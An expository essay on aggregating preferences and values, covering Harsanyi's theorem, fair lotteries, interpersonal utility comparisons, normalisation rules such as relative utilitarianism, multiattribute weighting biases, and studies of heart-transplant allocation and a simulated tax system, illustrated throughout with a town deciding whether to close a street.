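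Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi and call Rawls's grounds for excluding probabilities "spurious". They seem right about this, because the equal chance is a way of requiring the observer to give everyone the same consideration, not an estimate of anything. The argument for caution is harder to dismiss. Harsanyi's observer does not ignore how much each person fears a terrible outcome, since utilities from gambles already reflect that fear. But people still disagree about whether a society should be more cautious on its members' behalf than they are for themselves.

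### Fair lotteries

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the group's preferences satisfy expected utility theory. Suppose the town has a single parking permit, and Ana and Chloe need it equally, so giving it to Ana is as good as giving it to Chloe. Expected utility theory then implies that tossing a coin for the permit is as good as giving it to Ana outright. Yet most people would say the coin is better, because it gives both of them a chance.

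Harsanyi answered that the accidents of birth and life already distribute advantages at random, and asked why an official lottery should be any fairer. Another reply is that anyone who values tossing a coin should want to toss it again once it has landed, and so would never reach a decision.

In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and Segal (1992) show that a preference for fair lotteries need not have this consequence. They replace the independence axiom for the group with a weaker symmetry requirement. If two lotteries are equally good for the group, swapping their proportions in a mixture, for example from one-third and two-thirds to two-thirds and one-third, must leave the mixture equally good. They also require, contrary to independence, that an even chance of two lotteries that are equally good for the group be better than either alone when some people prefer one and others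 prefer the other. Together with the Pareto condition and a technical assumption of continuity, these requirements make the group's welfare a quadratic function of people's expected utilities.

With two people, one such function is the product. Suppose Ana and Chloe each have a utility of 2 with the permit and 1 without it. Giving it to Ana outright yields 2 × 1 = 2, while tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of 1.5, for a product of 2.25. A plan to toss again whenever Ana wins would give Ana a one-quarter chance from the start and Chloe three-quarters, for a product of 1.25 × 1.75, or about 2.19. Since this is lower than 2.25, a group that still takes account of the chance Chloe had will let the first toss stand if Ana wins. Epstein and Segal similarly say that drawing again may make things worse if nature's lottery has already given people a fair chance.

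Their proposal also changes how outcomes are ranked when no lottery is involved. The product ranks a guaranteed utility of 1.5 for each person above a guaranteed 2 for one and 1 for the other, although the sums are equal. For larger groups, a symmetric version of their function rewards a high mean utility and penalises variance. Giving up the group's independence axiom to allow for fair chances therefore removes Harsanyi's argument for the simple average, even for guaranteed outcomes.

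The philosopher John Broome has defended the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing the permit in a fair draw and losing it to favouritism are different outcomes for Chloe, so a group can prefer the coin without violating expected utility theory. This rescues the theorem only if people's utilities depend on how the decision was made, and the residents scored only the street.

### Whether the utilities measure welfare

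Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe preferences over gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is. Weymark later formalized the objection. Suppose welfare has its own scale, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other none, the sum is about 3.16. Under the theorem the group prefers the equal division, but utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare, would be indifferent because the total is 10 in both cases.

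Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who give this example, accept Sen's point but think the theorem is still important because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. With square-root utilities, each person would prefer 5 units of welfare for certain to an even chance of 10 or nothing, and the group is as averse to inequality as each person is to risk. Utilitarianism follows only if people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare, and many sensible people are not.

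Harsanyi thought that if policy should maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends him in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She argues that before decision theory, talk of well-being had no settled meaning precise enough to establish when one gain was twice another, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise using gambles. She also grants that the theorem supports only a weighted sum.

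Other ways to put numbers on welfare require their own assumptions. We could find out how many years in one state of health are worth a year in a better one, but this assumes that welfare adds up over time. Counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice assumes that welfare is pleasure and that every such step is equally large.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, respond to Sen without disputing that welfare could have an independent scale. They start from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options by the sum of people's utilities, and prove that anyone who obeys the theorem's conditions evaluates social states by a weighted version of that sum. This brings the theorem closer to utilitarianism, but again does not establish equal weights.

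The dispute affects which numbers the town should collect. Suppose Ana rates weekend closing as half as good as full closure, but would give up weekend closing only for a gamble with at least a 75 per cent chance of full closure. Harsanyi's theorem supports using 0.75 as her value for weekend closing in the sum. Anyone who averages the ratings instead needs a separate argument for adding them.

### Scores without utilities behind them

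In Harsanyi's proof, each person has a utility for every outcome. Fishburn's theory instead scores pairs of options directly. The scores are skew-symmetric (swapping the options changes only the sign), and the score between two lotteries is the expected score when one option is drawn independently from each. Brandl and Brandt recount that Fishburn and Gehrlein found in 1987 that unanimity no longer forces a weighted sum when preferences take this form, and that Turunen-Red and Weymark explored the problem further in 1999.

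Condorcet's three voters, with their circular rankings of A, B and C, show how the theorem fails. If each voter scores each pair of options only by direction, as +1 or −1, the voter prefers one lottery to another when an option drawn from the first is more likely to rank above an option drawn from the second than below it. For any two different lotteries, some voter strictly prefers the first and another strictly prefers the second. The Pareto condition therefore never applies, and the group may prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, even though two of the three voters prefer the opposite in each case.

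No positively weighted sum could produce those preferences. Each voter's scores for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to +1, as the residents' signs did around their own loop. Any positively weighted sum must therefore have a positive total for these three comparisons, but the group's total is negative. The town's residents are equally divided over their three options, and there are no two lotteries on which they all agree, but they have utilities. Any utility function the town could adopt for those options is a positively weighted sum of theirs.

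Brandl and Brandt restore the sum by adding independence of irrelevant alternatives, which links what the group prefers under one set of individual preferences to what it prefers under another. If people may rank the options in any way and the rule must also be anonymous, the only remaining rule adds up the directions of people's preferences and ignores their strengths. So adding this condition does not justify averaging scores like Ana's +0.40, whose size is supposed to matter.

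### Averaging choices instead of utilities

Choices between options do not reveal the strength of people's preferences on a common scale. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, avoid this problem by combining the probabilities with which people choose each option. Their version of the Pareto condition requires the planner, who decides for the group, to satisfy every linear inequality between choice probabilities that everyone in the group satisfies. For example, if everyone chooses one option at least twice as often as another, the planner must too. They prove that a planner meets this condition exactly when the planner's choice probabilities are a weighted average of everyone's, with each person's weight staying the same whatever the options.

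In their example, 90 per cent of one group prefer option $a$ to option $b$, while 70 per cent of an equally large group prefer $b$. If each person gains or loses 1 from having $a$ instead of $b$, the average gain is +0.2, and a planner who maximises average utility always chooses $a$. That violates the new condition, because both groups choose $b$ at least 10 per cent of the time. Averaging the groups' choices equally gives $a$ a probability of 0.6. If everyone in the second group cares three times as much, the average gain falls to −0.2 and the planner switches to $b$, but averaging choices still gives $a$ a probability of 0.6.

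Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey consider this stability an advantage because we can't tell from choices alone which version of the second group is real. They add that, if every group has a positive weight, averaging choices always achieves at least some fixed share of the highest possible average utility, while a planner who maximises utility on the wrong scale has no such guarantee.

The planner still has to choose the weights and be willing to decide by lottery. If the weights were equal and each resident always chose the option they preferred, the town would in effect pick one resident at random and do what that person wanted, closing the street with probability one-third. The probability would still be one-third if Chloe lost her livelihood when the street closed.

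## Putting different people's scores on one scale

If Chloe's scores were halved, the average would favor closing the street, even though her preferences hadn't changed. Limiting scores to between −1 and 1 doesn't prevent this, because Chloe might keep a score of 1 for a change that would ruin her life, while Ana uses it for the best thing the council could plausibly do. Similarly, a Celsius and a Fahrenheit thermometer can both run from 0 to 100, but a reading of 40 means a different temperature on each.

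If one point from Chloe is worth $k$ points from Ana or Ben, the residents' overall scores add up to 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.40$k$, which is positive when $k$ is below 0.75. So the town needs to know only whether $k$ is above or below 0.75, not its exact value. Economists have long disputed whether such a question has an answer.

### Whether such comparisons are possible

Lionel Robbins argued in a 1932 essay that introspection shows each of us only our own mind, so no observation could establish that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Many readers took this as a ban on interpersonal comparisons. A commentary on Mises Wire, a site for free-market economics, points out that Robbins wanted people to keep making them, provided they admitted that treating people as having equal capacities for satisfaction is a value judgement. Robbins called the practical implications of his disagreement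 with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender" in his reply to him, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (reprinted in 1997).

Arrow took the harder line that these comparisons have no meaning, and built his theorem on it.

Harsanyi disagreed with both. In his 1955 paper he argued that we compare people all the time, by imagining ourselves in their place with their tastes. If two people behaved and expressed their feelings alike in every way we could observe, we would have no reason to suppose that one felt everything twice as strongly. Ana and Chloe are not alike, so comparing them also takes some knowledge of how temperament and upbringing affect what people feel. On this view, such comparisons are meaningful even though they can be mistaken.

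Sen thought comparability could be partial. We can be sure that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost, without knowing exactly how everyone's units compare. In the town, if the residents agree that Chloe's points are worth somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2 of the others', the street stays open whatever the exact figure. If they can agree only on a range from 0.5 to 1, the sum doesn't determine whether the street stays open.

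The difficulty of comparing scores also depends on what they measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that pleasure, which only the person having it can experience, is harder to compare than the satisfaction of desires, where getting everything one wants is a natural top of the scale. But a scale based on desires favours people with expensive tastes over those who have learned to want little. Resources are easier still to compare. The town could count each resident's extra minutes of travel, but this wouldn't measure how much they mind.

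### What each kind of comparison allows

Sen's informational approach, which he set out in 1970, specifies which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them and requires the group's ranking to stay the same under those changes. For instance, if nothing connects Chloe's unit to anyone else's, multiplying all her utilities by ten must not affect the ranking, but it can change a ranking based on adding up utilities.

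| What we can compare between people | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Stretching and shifting each person's utilities separately | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Units (gains and losses) | Stretching everyone's by the same factor, shifting each person's separately | The sum |
| Levels (who is better off) | Applying one increasing function to everyone's | Maximin, and leximin, which breaks ties by looking at the next worst off |
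| Ratios to a shared zero point | Multiplying everyone's by the same factor | All of these, and sums that give extra weight to the badly off |

Utilities derived from gambles record more than an order, but d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, explain why this extra information doesn't help in the first row. Arrow's independence condition requires the group to rank two options using only people's utilities for those two. With two options, we can always stretch and shift a person's utilities until the better one has 1 and the worse one 0, which leaves just the direction of the preference. A person's utilities can show that one gain is twice another only if they cover at least three options.

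In the second row, the sum is the only rule that satisfies some further conditions. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that with three or more options, if we can compare gains but not levels, then independence, anonymity and the strong Pareto condition together imply that the group must rank options by total utility. (Independence here lets the group use people's utilities for the two options, not just their order.)

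Suppose there are two people, Ana and Chloe. Ana has a utility of 5 under one option and 2 under another, while Chloe has 1 and 4. Utility levels mean nothing here, so we can subtract 2 from both of Ana's utilities and 1 from both of Chloe's without changing how the options rank. The options become (3, 0) and (0, 3), which differ only in who has which utility, so by anonymity they are equally good. The same steps work for any two options with equal totals. If one option has a higher total than another, it is as good as a third option that has the same total as it and gives both people more than the lower-total option does. The Pareto condition ranks this third option above the lower-total one, so the higher-total option is better too.

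Subtracting different amounts from Ana and Chloe removed the information about which of them was worse off. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that their assumption about what we can compare rules out concern for distribution. They also suggest that if we allow interpersonal comparisons at all, it is natural to assume we can compare both levels and gains (full comparability). Maskin's *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* calls their informational basis "somewhat arbitrary" and derives a similar result with full comparability. But full comparability does not by itself lead to the sum, because leximin is also possible under the conditions of a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

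The town's pairwise scores fit the second row because they record changes and contain no levels. But that only reflects what the survey asked. The residents may know which of them is worst off, and the town could ask them.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem. Roberts (2006) is less hopeful, arguing in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when we can compare both gains and levels, the available rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

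### Rescaling by formula

A town that doesn't want to judge how much Chloe minds can apply the same formula to everyone's utilities before adding them. Range normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1:

$$\hat u_i(x)=\frac{u_i(x)-\min u_i}{\max u_i-\min u_i}.$$

Equal-variance normalisation subtracts each person's mean utility over the options and divides by the standard deviation, so that everyone's utilities are equally spread out. One equal-sum normalisation sets each person's worst option to 0 and then scales their utilities to add up to 1, as if each person had one vote to divide among the options.

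None of these depends on the units people started with. If Chloe halves all her utilities, the formula undoes it. But they needn't agree with one another. Applied to the earlier choice between the open street, weekend closing and full closure, they give these totals:

| | Open | Weekends | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | **0** | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Range from 0 to 1 | 1.50 | **1.75** | 1.11 |
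| Equal variance | 0.03 | **0.79** | −0.82 |
| Equal sum | **1.23** | 1.10 | 0.67 |

Weekend closing wins under the first two formulas mainly because of Ben. His utilities run only from −0.10 to +0.10, so range normalisation multiplies them by five, while it multiplies Chloe's, which cover 0.45, by about 2.2. Ben's mild liking for weekend closing then has a large influence on the result. The equal-sum formula helps Chloe instead. She dislikes both closures almost equally, so nearly all of her single vote goes to the open street, whereas Ana and Ben divide theirs between two options.

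Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the usual reasons for normalising utilities. The main ones are that nobody should gain influence by scaling up all their numbers, and that giving each voter the same total to spread resembles giving each one an equal say. Some researchers normalise for a reason Aziz calls "self-serving", because without limits on utilities they can't prove that a method gets anywhere near the highest possible welfare.

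The argument that people should have an equal say is a good one for voting, but it doesn't show that they stand to gain or lose equal amounts.

Aziz's own justification avoids comparing people. If an option achieves 90 per cent of the highest possible total of normalised utilities, none of them negative, then no other option would let everyone give up a tenth of their utility and still be at least as well off as under the first, with someone better off. Any such option would have a total above the maximum, which is impossible. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten doesn't affect this guarantee, so it holds even if the normalised numbers don't measure welfare. But the guarantee is weak because it rules out only options that are substantially worse for everybody than some alternative.

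### Axioms for the range from 0 to 1

Adding up utilities after range normalisation is called relative utilitarianism. It violates Arrow's independence condition, because a person's best and worst options affect how the group ranks two other options. Its defenders therefore have to explain what is wrong with the condition, which *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) calls "an unfortunate idea" to impose on ethical methods of aggregation.

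Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives a simple example against Arrow's condition. One person has utilities of 1, 0 and $\alpha$ for three options, and another has 0, 1 and $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the third option is almost as good as each person's favorite, and it seems the obvious choice. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, it is barely better than each person's worst option. Each person ranks the options the same way in both cases, so Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking to stay the same too.

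Dhillon and Mertens replaced the condition in 1999 with a weaker one, independence of redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if there is a lottery over the remaining options that everyone finds exactly as good. Preferences about redundant options must not affect how the group ranks the rest. In Brandl's example, an even chance of the first two options gives both people 0.5, so the third is redundant only when $\alpha$ is 0.5. The condition therefore no longer forces the group ranking to be the same when $\alpha$ is 0.01 as when it is 0.99. Dhillon and Mertens combined this condition with anonymity, continuity and weakened forms of Arrow's other conditions, and proved that only relative utilitarianism satisfies them all.

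Brandl extends the result to people who disagree about probabilities as well as outcomes. The group averages everyone's beliefs and separately adds up their normalised utilities. For the town, this would mean asking Ana and Chloe how likely closing the street is to prevent accidents and, separately, how much they care about accidents.

Peitler and Schlag stay closer to Arrow, and motivate their version with an example by Pearce. A planner must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under the first, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first option. Anyone who knows what is at stake would choose the second, but a planner who sees only how the children rank these two options can't tell what is at stake.

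Peitler and Schlag supply the missing information by imagining four more options, in each of which a different one of the other four children dies. Losing one toy is trivial compared with dying. If each child's scale runs from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best, and losing a toy lowers each of the four children's scores by 0.001, the first option totals 4 and the second almost 5.

The extra options can be hypothetical, as long as we know what the children would think of them. Peitler and Schlag therefore distinguish two rules. One takes each person's range over the setting, meaning every possible option, and the other takes it over the menu, meaning the options actually available. The setting rule weakens Arrow's independence condition, while the menu rule keeps that condition but weakens his assumption that removing an option from the menu never changes the ranking of the others.

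In each case, the weakened condition still applies to an option that falls within everyone's existing range. We can see how this leads to equal weights by adding an option to the town's menu that is as good for Ana as her best existing one and as bad for Ben and Chloe as their worst, then adding a similar option favouring Ben and another favouring Chloe. None lies outside anyone's range, so the town's ranking of its original options must stay the same. The axioms also make the town indifferent among the three new options, since each is best for one person and worst for the rest. By Harsanyi's theorem the town adds up weighted utilities, so on the scale from 0 to 1 the three options are worth Ana's weight, Ben's weight and Chloe's weight. Since the town is indifferent among the options, these weights must be equal.

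The menu rule gives the wrong answer in the kindergarten example. If only the two original options are available, each child's better option counts as 1 and the worse as 0, so the extra toys win by 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag recommend the setting rule for public policy and the menu rule for bargaining, where options that nobody would accept shouldn't affect what counts as a fair share.

According to *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023), the claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons is false if read narrowly but compatible with current theory if read more broadly. Relative utilitarianism, for example, requires no information about how Ana's feelings compare with Chloe's, but it gives the distance from worst to best the same value for both.

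### An option that nobody would choose

When the only options are the open and the closed street, range normalisation is equivalent to a majority vote. Each resident gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so the street stays open by 2 to 1.

Suppose the council adds a third plan, which would close the street to bicycles as well as cars. The table sets each resident's worst option to 0 and keeps everyone's gain or loss from the ordinary closure the same. The normalised utilities are in brackets.

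| | Open | Closed | Third plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 (0) | 0.40 (1) | 0.20 (0.50) |
| Ben | 0.90 (1) | 0.80 (0.89) | 0 (0) |
| Chloe | 0.80 (1) | 0.40 (0.50) | 0 (0) |
| **Total** | 1.70 (2) | 1.60 (2.39) | 0.20 (0.50) |

The street now closes. All three residents think the third plan is worse than the ordinary closure, and nobody has changed their mind about the other two options. A councillor who wanted the street closed could get that result by proposing something nobody wants.

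Arrow called the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason, as Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency*. They propose measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries for which no alternative makes one person better off without making another worse off. The third plan isn't on the frontier, so it no longer affects anyone's scale, and the street stays open. Their measure gives each option's average loss compared with the best one available. It is 0 for the open street, 0.33 for the closed street and 3.5 for the third plan.

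This only partly solves the problem. If Ana valued the third plan at 0.50 instead of 0.20, it would be her favourite and belong to the frontier. The totals would then be 2 for the open street, 2.19 for the closed street and 1 for the third plan, so the street would close again. To influence the decision, the councillor would need one supporter for the bad plan.

The new option does show, however, that with the ordinary closure Ben would lose only a ninth of the most he could lose, whereas a majority vote counted his objection as heavily as anyone's. If this were the only change, it would be an improvement, and the street would still stay open, because Ben's 0.11 and Chloe's 1 together exceed Ana's 1.

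The street closes because Chloe's objection also shrinks, from 1 to 0.5, while Ana's gain still counts as 1. This is harder to defend, because Chloe loses as much from the closure as before, and all that has changed is that there is now an option she would hate even more. The open street is still Ana's worst option, so her scale doesn't change. If the third plan were as far below the open street for Ana as the closure is above it, her gain would count as 0.5 too, and the street would stay open.

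So extra options are useful when they let us compare everyone's preferences with something similarly important to all of them, such as death in the case of the five children. Being on the agenda is no reason to assume that an option has this similar importance. The setting rule would protect the town against a councillor's tactics if it fixed the range of conceivable options before anyone made a proposal. But somebody must still decide which streets are conceivable, and Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner free to tailor the context could justify almost any choice.

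### When the original scale means something

Normalising can also discard a good scale. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers two people who want the same item, which one values at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the first. A rule that ignores units has to treat this case the same as one where both value the item at $50.

Money is a common unit, but a richer person may offer more for something than a poorer person who wants it more. Peitler and Schlag show how the choice of scale can matter for prices. In their example, a firm charges students $20 and adults $35, and the government is deciding whether to require a single price, which would be $30. The standard measure, consumer surplus, adds up how much more people would have been willing to pay than they did. A single price would lower students' surplus from $10,000 to $2,500 and raise adults' from $61,250 to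 $80,000, so the total would rise from $71,250 to $82,500.

Peitler and Schlag instead measure each group's surplus as a share of what it would be if the firm sold at cost. Moving to the single price lowers the students' share from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' share from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, separate prices score higher on this normalised measure. The adults could in principle compensate the students and still be better off, and the single price would then score higher on both measures, but governments rarely arrange such payments. If students made up less than about 29 per cent of customers, the single price would score higher on the normalised measure even without compensation.

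### Averaging priorities for heart transplants

Some researchers normalise the weights people give to different goals instead of their utilities for particular options. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked 26 members of academic communities to compare possible results of the American system for allocating donor hearts. Each result had six features, such as the years of life gained per donor and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. An algorithm estimated the weight each respondent gave to each feature after an average of about 40 comparisons per person.

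Answers to such comparisons show only the ratios between a person's weights. Doubling all six weights would predict the same choices, so the researchers had to put everyone's weights on a common scale before averaging. Their formula scales each person's weights to a vector of length 1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1. Zilberstein and colleagues say that averaging requires some common normalisation, and that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1.

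Scaling each person's weights to add up to 1 can lead to a different decision than scaling them as a vector to length 1. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about years of life and survival on the waiting list. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weights are 0.75 for years of life and 0.25 for survival. If each person's weights have length 1, the second respondent has a weight of 0.71 on each feature, and the averages are about 0.85 and 0.35. With both features on scales from 0 to 1, a policy that improves years of life by 0.10 and worsens survival by 0.27 is a slight improvement by the first method and a slight loss by the second. Scaling to length 1 gives more total weight to people who care about several things. With six features, someone who cares about all of them equally has about 2.4 times the total weight of someone who cares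 about only one.

In the study, years of life received the highest average weight (0.37, with the weights rescaled to add up to 1), followed by survival on the waiting list (0.28). The distance a heart travels received only 0.04. Zilberstein and colleagues used the averages to train an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation based on historical records from 2019. Measured by the respondents' combined utility, the policy achieved 95 per cent of what was possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 per cent for the current policy. Because both percentages are calculated from the combined utility, they can't show whether the researchers combined the respondents' priorities in the right way.

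This hardly matters for the comparison with the current policy. The trained policy did better on every feature except distance, so any method that gives distance little weight would rank it higher. It matters more for the comparison with a simple policy of giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life. The simple policy did slightly better on years of life and on the share of patients receiving a transplant, while the trained policy did better for disadvantaged patients. Their overall scores were 0.430 and 0.441, a gap small enough that scaling the 26 people's weights differently might close it.

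## Averaging over values: what equal weight assumes

Ana's overall +0.40 for closing the street is an average of +0.9 for safety and −0.1 for freedom. Calculating it doesn't require comparing Ana's feelings with Chloe's, so the disputes about comparing people don't arise. But Ana still has to compare a gain in safety with a loss of freedom, and so does a town that wants one policy for both.

Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with such choices, usually add up scores for separate criteria. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, mention a study for the US Air Force that used 134 criteria to compare 43 proposed systems.

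Taking an unweighted mean over values requires four assumptions. The scores for different values must share a scale. Each value's contribution must not depend on how an option scores on the others. A gain on one value must be able to make up for any loss on another, and nothing may be counted under more than one value.

### What a full point is worth

In the standard additive model, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, the value of an option $x$ is

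$$V(x)=\sum_v w_v\,u_v(x),$$

where $u_v$ runs from 0 at the worst level of value $v$ to 1 at the best, and the weights $w_v$ add up to 1. The weight on safety is therefore what it is worth to go from the worst level of safety to the best. Equal weights mean that this improvement matters exactly as much as going from the worst level of freedom to the best. Until someone says what those levels are, "equal weight" has no definite meaning.

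Suppose a freedom score of 1 in the town stands for the strictest traffic rule the council has ever considered. If it stood for a change one-fifth larger, every freedom score would shrink by a sixth, and the residents' freedom scores would add up to −1.17 instead of −1.40. Their safety scores would still add up to +1.20, so the street would close, even though the weights were still equal and nobody had changed their mind.

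*Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) keeps all scores between −1 and 1 to compare results for different values. But a shared range doesn't make a point on one value's scale worth as much as a point on another's, just as it doesn't for scores from different people.

In theory, a value needs more weight when the options differ more widely on it, but people who choose their own weights often overlook this. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed. In those in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, direct ratings of importance did not change with the range.

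### Values that depend on one another

How much quiet would Ana give up for more freedom to drive? If her answer depends on how safe the street is, no additive model can represent her preferences. With three or more values, such a model requires mutual preferential independence, which means that a person's trade-offs among any of the values don't depend on the levels of the rest. (With only two values, a related condition on trade-offs takes its place.)

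Preferential independence guarantees that some set of scores adds up correctly, but not that people give those scores when they consider each value separately. Smith and Dyer wrote their article as an argument between themselves because Smith had thought that this condition was enough, and Dyer had not.

Their example is a person who judges a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a factor for consumption. Preferential independence holds, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But if an analyst asks which quality of life is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, whereas the halfway point on the logarithmic scale, where the scores add up correctly, is about 0.45.

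The difference can reverse a decision. The person prefers 18 years at a quality of 0.5 to 2 years in perfect health with the same consumption, by 2.12 to 1.41. If each criterion is scored separately, quality runs from 0 at 0.2 to 1 at perfect health, and length runs from 0 at no years to 1 at 50 years. The shorter life then gets 1 for quality and 0.2 for length, a total of 1.2. The longer life gets 0.375 and 0.6, a total of 0.975, so adding the scores favours the shorter life.

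The problem is that better health is worth more to this person in a longer life. Adding up separate scores also requires difference independence, which means that an improvement on one value is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. This could easily fail in the town, because being free to walk in the road is worth little when the road is dangerous. A plan that makes the road both safe and open to walkers may therefore be better than its separate scores suggest.

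Some theorists doubt that "how big an improvement is this?" is a clear question, because no choice corresponds to the answer. Smith tried to avoid the question by asking how much money people would pay for each improvement. Dyer pointed out that adding those amounts requires the same kind of independence, since what people would pay for one improvement must not depend on how much money they have.

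### Counting safety twice

Suppose the town replaces safety on its list with child safety and pedestrian safety, and each resident gives both the score they gave safety. Ana's mean rises from +0.40 to +0.57, Ben's from −0.10 to 0, and Chloe's from −0.40 to −0.23. The group mean rises from −0.033 to +0.111, so the town closes the street.

Opponents of the closure could respond by splitting freedom into freedom to drive and freedom to park. If both parts kept the old freedom scores, the group's mean would return to −0.033, so whoever writes the list of values can decide the result without changing any scores.

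Child safety and pedestrian safety overlap, because a child hit while walking counts under both. Removing the overlap isn't enough, however. The town could divide safety into the safety of children and the safety of adults, which have nobody in common, and safety would still get two-thirds of the weight. One solution is to give safety as a whole half the weight and divide that half between its parts. This restores the original result, but somebody still has to decide which values are main headings and which are parts. (Some voting rules have a similar weakness when someone adds a near-copy of an option.)

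Letting people choose their own weights doesn't remove the problem either. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described using three to six criteria. Objectives described in more detail received more weight. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* suggests that this happens because people start by dividing the weight equally among the listed items, then adjust too little towards what they really think. Its results from employees of an electric utility support this explanation. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, caution that such findings had rested on averages over large groups, which don't describe what individuals do.

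### Losses that no gain should buy off

If closing the street cut off the only ambulance route to some of the houses, many people would say the town must not do it, however quiet and pleasant the street became. A mean can't represent that judgment, because a large enough gain on one value makes up for any loss on another.

Limiting the scores makes the problem worse. No loss can score below −1, so with ten equally weighted values, a gain of 0.12 on each of nine outweighs the worst possible loss on the tenth.

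The town could stop the closure by giving emergency access a very large weight, but then a trivial improvement in access could outweigh serious losses on everything else. People object to access falling below an acceptable level, and a loss of 0.3 lowers the mean by the same amount whether or not it crosses that level. Pairwise scores record only changes, so they don't show where that level is.

A better approach is to exclude any option that breaches the minimum standard and average the scores only for the rest. This works if the standard allows some risk. Almost any change to a street could delay an ambulance, so a town that accepted no risk of delay would have no options left. The axioms behind Harsanyi's argument also rule out such absolute priorities. But to set an acceptable level of risk, the town has to decide how much access it will give up for other things, so it can't avoid trade-offs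 completely.

### Equality and fairness in a simulated tax system

Some models of value alignment combine values without averaging. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, simulate a society of 200 agents who each start with a random amount of money between 0 and 100. In each of ten rounds, the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and is then redistributed among them. An agent's tax rate and share of the fund depend on its wealth quintile. Ten agents always try to evade the tax, and those who are caught pay it plus a fine.

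The model scores the final state on two values:

$$\text{equality}=1-2G,\qquad \text{fairness}=2p-1.$$

Here $G$ is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. $p$ is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth, so "fairness" means that evaders become poor. Montes and Sierra combine the values by multiplying the scores, so a high combined score requires doing well on both. If both scores are negative, they make the result negative.

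They used a search algorithm to find the tax rates, shares, fines and chances of detection that scored highest on each measure. They also looked for the rules that maximized the lower of the two scores.

| Rules chosen to maximise | Equality | Fairness | Product | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.26 | 0.335 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.765 |
| Product | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.795 |
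| The lower score | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.740 |

The rules that were best for equality left only 36 per cent of evaders in the poorest fifth, and in the run that Montes and Sierra illustrate, most evaders ended up among the richest agents. The rules that were best for fairness did less damage to equality. They took about 70 per cent of the wealth of the two richest groups in each round and gave the largest share of the fund to the middle group. The poorest group paid and received almost nothing, which kept evaders there once they had become poor. It also kept others there. At least 30 of the group's 40 members had paid their taxes, since there are only ten evaders.

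Of these four sets of rules, the simple average also favours the one chosen to maximise the product, so multiplying makes little difference to the winner. (Montes and Sierra didn't search for the rules with the highest average, which might be different again.)

Multiplying also has a serious defect, because the combined score can fall when both values improve. If the agents pay no tax and nothing changes, equality is 0.34, fairness is −0.59 and the combined score is −0.22. The rules that are best for equality raise equality to 0.95 and fairness to −0.28, yet the combined score falls to −0.26. This happens because raising equality can make the product more negative when fairness is negative. Multiplying therefore violates the Pareto condition as applied to values, which the simple average satisfies. Measuring both values from 0 to 1 would avoid this.

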